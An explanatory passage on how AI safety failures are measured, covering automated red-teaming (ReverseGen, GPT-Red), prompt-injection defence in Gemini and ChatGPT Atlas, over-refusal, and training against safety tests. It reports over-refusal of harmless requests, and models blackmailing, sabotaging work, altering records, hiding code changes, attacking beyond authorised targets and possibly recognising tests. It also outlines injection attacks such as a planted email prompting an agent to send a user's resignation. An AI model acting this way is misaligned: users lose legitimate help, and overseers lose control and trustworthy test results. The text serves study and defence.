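The formula for Q_fail also applies to safety. The failure weight w(x) is 1 if the model's response is harmful or dishonest, or if someone has manipulated the model into working against its user, and 0 otherwise. Most safety prompts have no answer key, so a classifier or another language model usually assigns w(x).

Well-trained models rarely respond harmfully to ordinary requests, so testers search for requests that produce harmful responses instead of relying on a sample of ordinary ones. If the search draws requests from a distribution S, S replaces Q in the formula.

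The share of attempts that succeed, E_S[w], depends on the skill of the search as well as on the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an automated tester found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Neither figure is the rate at which the model fails in use. Weighting each failure by Q/S would recover that rate, as it does when estimating rare failures, but nobody knows how often real users would send a request that a search invented. For attackers, Q also changes over time, because they drop methods that stop working.

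### ReverseGen

In *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Li, Gao and colleagues trained a model to search for failures. In their system, ReverseGen, a proposer model writes questions and a target model answers them.

For safety, the proposer first sees three harmful requests from a public dataset, HH-RLHF, and learns to write a fourth. It then writes 50,000 new requests. The target answers them, and a safety classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues pair a request that led to an unsafe answer, x⁺, with one that didn't, x⁻, and train the proposer to minimise

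−log σ(β · log[M(x⁺) / M₀(x⁺)] − β · log[M(x⁻) / M₀(x⁻)])

where M is the probability the proposer gives a request, M₀ is that probability before the current round of training, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β is 0.1. This is direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse outputs. The loss starts at 0.69. If the proposer doubles the probability of x⁺ and halves that of x⁻, the loss falls to 0.63. The table shows the share of its requests that led to unsafe answers.

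| Proposer | Target | Before this training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Vicuna-7B | 6.7% | 19.8% | 32.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 5.4% | 22.6% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 8.5% |

The targets stayed the same throughout, so Vicuna was no less safe at 88% than at 5%.

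Li and colleagues gave the target each request that had drawn an unsafe answer again, this time with a hint asking for a safe response. If the new answer was still unsafe, they replaced it with a fixed refusal. They then fine-tuned Vicuna on the requests and safe answers, plus an equal amount of ordinary helpful data. The control used a proposer trained to write harmful requests but not to find ones that caused failures. The last column uses the percentages to calculate the total number of unsafe answers to the 1,683 requests in the three tests.

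| Vicuna's training data | HH-RLHF | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 3.5% | 24% | 99 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, control | 1.4% | 1.2% | 4% | 25 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, ReverseGen | 2.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B, control | 2.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 32 |
| Llama-2-7B, ReverseGen | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 19 |

The control got most of the improvement without the trained search. ReverseGen did better than the control on the two outside tests, but with the smaller proposer it did worse on HH-RLHF, and the total was the same. The training sets also differed in size. The control's proposers probably found only 500 to 700 failures in 10,000 tries, while the trained proposers supplied 2,994 and 8,890.

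Some of the recorded failures may not have been failures. In one example attack on Llama-2-7B-chat, a person asks for safer ways than cryptocurrency to invest a friend's inheritance, and the model suggests options such as dividend-paying stocks. In another, a person wants to find a former colleague, and the model declines to give personal information but suggests asking mutual friends. If the classifier marked these answers unsafe, many people would disagree. Settling that disagreement requires someone to choose a policy on which answers are unsafe, unlike correcting a mathematics answer key, which anyone can do by working through the problem.

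For honesty, Li and colleagues counted a multiple-choice question as a failure if Vicuna was unsure of the answer. To measure this, they asked each question ten times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is high when they are spread over many options. They then trained Vicuna to add "I am unsure" on such questions. Like the rule in Xiaomi-OCR-0, this measure misses errors that the model makes the same way every time.

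The score was average precision, which is higher when the answers the model is most confident in are right. With 2,448 training questions, it was 0.685 for the control, 0.703 for ReverseGen and 0.701 for human-written questions. With 10,000, it was 0.729 for the control and 0.763 for ReverseGen. The search helped a little with the same number of questions, but the 8.84% gain over human data that the paper emphasises comes from having four times as many questions.

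In mathematics, the search made no clear difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 79.9% on GSM8K before training, 81.4% after training on the control's questions and 80.9% after training on ReverseGen's. On GSM-Plus, which alters the GSM8K problems, the scores were 58.8%, 59.0% and 59.3%. Both proposers started from problems the target had failed, so this experiment tests only the search, not the value of starting from failures.

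### Prompt injection in Gemini and ChatGPT

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind searched for such attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 on those that worked. In the tests, the attacker wants the model to send out private information, such as a passport number.

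To get a good response to each attack, Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Like ReverseGen's hint, the warning lets the model write its own corrections. The researchers wanted the training responses to stay close to the model's usual ones, to avoid making it worse at other things.

The first test used 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Training may not explain the whole drop, because the search had selected attacks that worked on Gemini 2.0, and some of them would probably fail on any other model. The second test used attacks found by searching against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table shows the highest success rate that each search method reached.

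| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (natural language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (natural language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Attack success rates fell by 47 points on average for both, so the training carried over to a new tool. But an attacker can pick the best method, which still worked 94.6% of the time on the calendar tool and needed only half as many queries as on Gemini 2.0.

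Combining training with the warning in the prompt during use cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had limited the same method to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning. The warning's drawback is that users sometimes want a model to share private information with someone they trust.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. An attacker model tries each attack on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed against it. In one attack found this way, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI released a retrained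 agent but did not report how often attacks succeeded before or after retraining. It considers prompt injection unlikely to be fully solved.

In such cycles, the attacker and defender take turns training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that this makes each side overfit to the other's current flaws. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's attacker and a varied group of defenders at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. The failures therefore keep up with the defenders as they change, unlike the failures used to set a fixed failure weight.

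OpenAI then used the finished attacker to train GPT-5.6. One class of attack that had succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections, which place the attack in the user's own message. But attackers can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also found new threats as it scaled up the search, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

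### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful response, just as the driving model avoided pedestrians by braking beside every parked vehicle.

Even a slight increase in refusals of harmless requests can affect many people, because these requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and training cuts harmful answers to those requests from 20% to 2% but raises refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 3%. Per million requests, the training prevents 180 harmful answers and adds about 20,000 needless refusals. This could be worth it if the 180 answers would have helped someone build a weapon, but not if they were mildly rude jokes, and a binary weight counts both kinds of answer equally.

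Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest (2023), which includes harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). Llama-2-70B-chat fully refused 38% of them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that training on a few hundred safety examples made a model much safer, but training on too many made it refuse safe requests that resembled unsafe ones.

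Li and colleagues tried to protect Vicuna's helpfulness with ordinary helpful data, but they didn't test the model on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Writing a harmless counterpart for each failure, like the driving study's streets with no pedestrian, would help.

Avoiding needless refusals is easier with prompt injection, because each attack sits inside a legitimate task and a defender that refuses the whole task earns no reward for completing it. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusal with tasks designed for this and found its normal capabilities unaffected, but gives no figures. Shi and colleagues report that an adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 model matched other top models on a public leaderboard of user preferences, which is only a rough check on needless refusals.

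A model can also become too suspicious of the material it reads. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6, notes that the models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injections. GPT-6 Sol also still fails on about 1 in 35 indirect injections, with a score of 97.13%.

### Training on the test and keeping tests back

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to a safety test when developers train a model on scenarios like it. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios where this would serve their assigned goals. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well.

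| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test's nearly eliminated failures on the test but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. Training on the advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model has nothing to gain, gave better audit results with 1/28 as much data. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on scenarios like the test's is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

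Passing a safety test is informative only if a misaligned model would probably fail it. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being broadly misaligned, and a misaligned model passes the test 10% of the time while a sound one passes 95% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment to about 10%. If training on similar scenarios raises the pass rate to 98% for a misaligned model and 99% for a sound one, the probability stays at about 50% after a pass.

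Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises the further concern that such training may teach a model to recognise tests. (CoT is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even new tests of the same style would give misleading results.

There is still a good case for training on known failures, because leaving a known attack unfixed to preserve a test exposes users to it. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to one jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safety rules). When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI a set of jailbreaks that worked against its monitoring systems, OpenAI used the set both to improve the systems and to measure them. A better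 score on that set confirms the repair but is weak evidence of how the systems will handle jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

Broader training isn't a dependable substitute either. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effect of training on documents about aligned AI faded as the tests became less like the training material, and was undetectable on tests of agents.

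So developers need to keep some tests out of training. For safety, they should hold back whole kinds of situation, because holding back individual questions probably isn't enough. The automated audits, for example, found problems that more blackmail scenarios would have missed. Developers also need new searches for failures, ideally by outsiders. After Anthropic reported progress on the blackmail tests, a broader search described on its alignment blog found frontier models altering records and hiding a code change.

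Two tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest how much the choice of test can matter. After AI systems attacked real targets during a security exercise, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's own simulated exercises. A developer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was gone. Overfitting may not be the cause of the discrepancy, since the tests differ and neither source says that OpenAI trained Astra on its own test.
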